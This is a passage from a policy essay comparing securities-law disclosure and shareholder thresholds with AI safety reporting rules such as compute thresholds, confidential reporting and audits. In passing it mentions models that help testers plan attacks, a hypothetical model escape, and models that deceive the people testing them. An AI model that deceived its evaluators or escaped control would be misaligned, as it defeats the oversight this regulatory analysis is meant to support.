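This difference undermines the usual case for exempting wealthy investors. The exemption is based on the assumption that they can get information for themselves, and the examples of the two smaller laboratories suggest that they can. DeepSeek's outside investors receive financial information that the public does not, 机器之心 reports. Nvidia decided to invest in Safe Superintelligence after close contact with its secret research, according to 智东西, and would have learned much less from a 10-K. These investors do not need a federal reporting rule, but their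 ability to bargain does not help anyone else, and the number of other people a developer's models could harm does not depend on how wealthy its shareholders are.

Shareholders also have different concerns. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (June 2026) asked SpaceX to change its rules on voting, independent directors, lawsuits and conflicts of interest. It also objected that early share sales by insiders would make it harder for other investors to sue over a false prospectus. These are reasonable demands from shareholders, but SpaceX could meet all of them without disclosing anything more about Grok.

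The line between investors and bystanders is not always clear. Renta (2026) notes in *SpaceX Took Official Step To Go Public* that the Nasdaq exchange now lets large new listings into a popular index much sooner. People saving for retirement through an index fund may own shares in an AI developer without having considered it. Still, the law already protects what they own, and they can lose no more than they put in.

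The larger problem is that publishing a safety report does not by itself put financial pressure on a developer. Bad news in a company's accounts can lower its share price and make new capital more expensive, even if no official reads them. But if a developer reports that its model helped testers plan an attack, customers may keep buying the model because it is also good at writing software. Someone with the authority to demand changes therefore has to read the report. The EU's AI Office has some of that authority, but copying the SEC's filing duties would not create it elsewhere.

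### What it costs to stay below a threshold

A private company can largely control its shareholder count. It can refuse share transfers, and it can take $100 million from one fund instead of $1 million from each of a hundred people. Neither choice changes its product. Training compute affects a developer's product more directly. A developer that stays below 10^26 operations has to accept a weaker model or find a more efficient training method, and most leading developers have preferred to buy more chips.

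The shareholder count used to be similarly tied to the business, because companies like Google used shares to attract staff. Staying under the limit would have meant paying people differently or hiring fewer. Once Congress excluded employees from the count, a company could grow without moving closer to the limit.

The difficulty of avoiding a compute threshold is a better reason for preferring compute to shareholder counts than any claim that compute measures danger accurately. Companies usually make the cheapest change that gets them below a threshold, like the borrowing that Ewens and colleagues found. The other AI triggers are harder to avoid than a shareholder count but easier to avoid than a compute threshold. For example, a company can avoid a market valuation by refusing outside money, as DeepSeek did for three years, but only if its owner is rich.

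Developers also have easy ways to stay below a compute threshold, such as training a model on a stronger model's answers or letting it reason for longer. If these methods become good enough, the threshold could end up like the shareholder limit, with the number unchanged but few of the intended companies above it.

### Thresholds that go out of date in opposite directions

So far, though, the fixed shareholder limit has come to cover fewer of the companies Congress had in mind, while a fixed compute threshold covers more developers each year as chips become cheaper.

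Take the training run that costs about $140 million today. If the price of an operation halves every two and a half years, roughly its recent pace, the cost after *t* years is:

$140 million × 2^(−*t*/2.5)

The same run would cost about $35 million after five years and $9 million after ten. By then a university or a medium-sized company could afford it, while the leading developers would probably be far above the threshold.

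The history of the JOBS Act suggests that covering too many companies can be as risky as covering too few, even though a regulator can ignore reports it does not need. The shareholder limit had covered community banks and family firms almost by accident. Their inclusion made the technology companies' case more sympathetic, and Congress raised the limit for everyone. A compute threshold that began to cover universities could create a similar alliance, and the largest developers might gain most from the relief.

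California and New York have some protection against this because their heaviest duties also require $500 million in revenue. The EU's threshold has no revenue test. The Commission can raise the threshold, but if it waits until small providers complain, it may have to negotiate the new number under pressure.

A threshold that misses too many companies causes less trouble for politicians than one that covers too many. A company that does not have to report has no reason to complain, and outsiders may not know enough about it to object. This may be one reason the shareholder count survived so long after people had explained its faults to Congress.

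### Public accounts and confidential warnings

A securities filing is public, follows a timetable and contains independently audited accounts. Each of these features is harder to copy in AI safety reporting.

Publishing a report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards would help criminals until the developer fixed the problem, and publishing details of how a company guards its weights would help thieves. Securities law deals with a limited version of this problem by letting a reporting company delay its Form 8-K on a cyberattack if the attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety. Dangerous disclosures might be common enough in AI that some kinds of report have to be confidential by default.

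The timing of useful disclosure also differs. An annual report covers a year that is already over, which is acceptable for judging whether a company made money. A warning about a dangerous model is most useful before training finishes, or at least before release. The Commerce rule proposed in 2024 would have required developers to report their plans for the next six months. Investors also value forecasts, but companies publish them cautiously because shareholders may sue if they prove wrong.

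Audits may be the hardest feature to transfer. An accountant can check revenue against contracts and bank records, using rules that thousands of companies follow. Evaluators have no equally settled standard for deciding whether a developer tested a model thoroughly enough for signs of deception. Two competent evaluators might run different tests and both be right about their own results. Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit, so readers of a safety framework mostly have to trust the company.

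Supporters of confidential reporting can understate how much scrutiny is lost when reports are not public. Thousands of analysts, journalists and competitors can look for mistakes in a public filing, but a small government office may be the only reader of a confidential one. A partial solution is to give the same company both kinds of duty, as the United States does with banks. American banks publish regular financial reports, while government examiners inspect the banks and keep their ratings confidential. The public reports give outsiders some way to judge whether the examiners are doing their job.

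### What Google's and Meta's filings have told regulators

Google has been a reporting company since 2004 and Facebook, now Meta, since 2012. If securities filings gave officials a good view of AI development, the filings of these two companies should provide one.

Their filings do let anyone follow their total research costs and data-centre spending, and see whether that spending is rising faster than revenue. This helps officials forecast demand for electricity or judge how much the economy depends on a few companies.

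Securities filings disclose much less about individual models than about the company as a whole. Since 2023 Alphabet has grouped the cost of developing its general AI models with other shared expenses, including corporate overheads. Meta reports results for its apps and for its virtual-reality business, but not separately for AI. In 2024 Meta published the training compute of its largest Llama 3.1 model, about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, in a technical paper, but securities law did not require it to. Google has generally not published the equivalent figure for its Gemini models.

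The federal government's behaviour is probably the best evidence that 10-K filings do not disclose which companies are training very large models or how they protect them. In January 2024, the Commerce Department had to send a mandatory survey to find out, although Google had been filing reports for nearly twenty years and Facebook for more than a decade.

Reporting status can still have some effect on what a company discloses about safety. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges over its risk disclosures. For more than two years it had told investors that someone might misuse its users' data, although it knew this had already happened in the case later linked to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The same principle could apply to a listed AI developer that described a model's escape as only a possibility after one had occurred. But Facebook discovered the misuse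 in 2015, the public learned of its scale from newspapers in 2018, and the SEC penalized the company a year later for misleading investors, not for the misuse itself.

Before the 2026 listings, Jia argued in *The LLM Public Offering* that filing an S-1 would force an AI developer to give a legally enforceable account of how it operates and what risks it poses. Jia accepts that SEC rules do not specifically address modern AI risks, and proposes that SEC staff, when reviewing filings, set stricter standards for what an AI company must treat as important to investors.

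The SpaceX and Anthropic filings largely confirmed the prediction about money. SEC staff could probably get more detail on safety by asking for it, especially about incidents that have already happened, but they would have to connect every question to investors' interests.

### Publicness and its limits

Langevoort and Thompson suspect that part of securities law has little to do with protecting investors and exists to make large, powerful businesses more accountable. They call this "publicness", meaning "what society demands of powerful institutions" in return for treating their power as legitimate. On this view, securities reports serve the public as well as investors, so they have an audience in common with AI reports.

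In a related argument, the law professor Ann Lipton pointed out in *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020) that people with no shares had come to rely on securities disclosure, and that they lose this information when large companies stay private. Her point applies well to AI developers, since an official who wanted to know whether OpenAI could pay its suppliers was in much the same position as a shareholder but had none of a shareholder's rights.

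This reply has merit and supports part of the comparison. It shows that an American law can require a powerful company to explain itself to the public without proof that the company has done harm. It also explains why the growth of private companies worried people who never meant to invest in them.

But the content of the reports still follows investors' interests. The Supreme Court has told companies to decide whether investors would consider an uncertain event important by weighing its probability against its likely size. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so damage beyond that point doesn't affect them as shareholders, and a risk that would alarm a government could look quite small in a prospectus. If a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage to other people, the expected damage is $5 billion, but the shareholders' expected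 loss is at most $1 billion, or 0.1 percent of the company's value.

Companies sometimes disclose such risks anyway, as Anthropic did in its S-1, but readers cannot judge from a broad warning how likely the catastrophe is.

The publicness argument also gives little support for using a shareholder count. Langevoort and Thompson call the number of holders of record an archaic measure. They want basic disclosure from smaller public companies and the full set of duties only from those with a "larger societal footprint". Lipton concluded that people who are not investors need a disclosure system of their own. If the purpose is to inform the public about powerful companies, a shareholder count is an odd way to choose which companies must report, and requiring only the facts that matter to investors would leave out some of what those companies should disclose.

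Renta, who works for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, reaches a similar position from the debate about shareholders' rights. Renta wants stronger governance rules for listed companies, but also wants Congress to set separate standards for how companies develop and use AI. The two demands are compatible because published accounts can show Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments, while finding out whether one of its models can deceive the people testing it requires examining the model.
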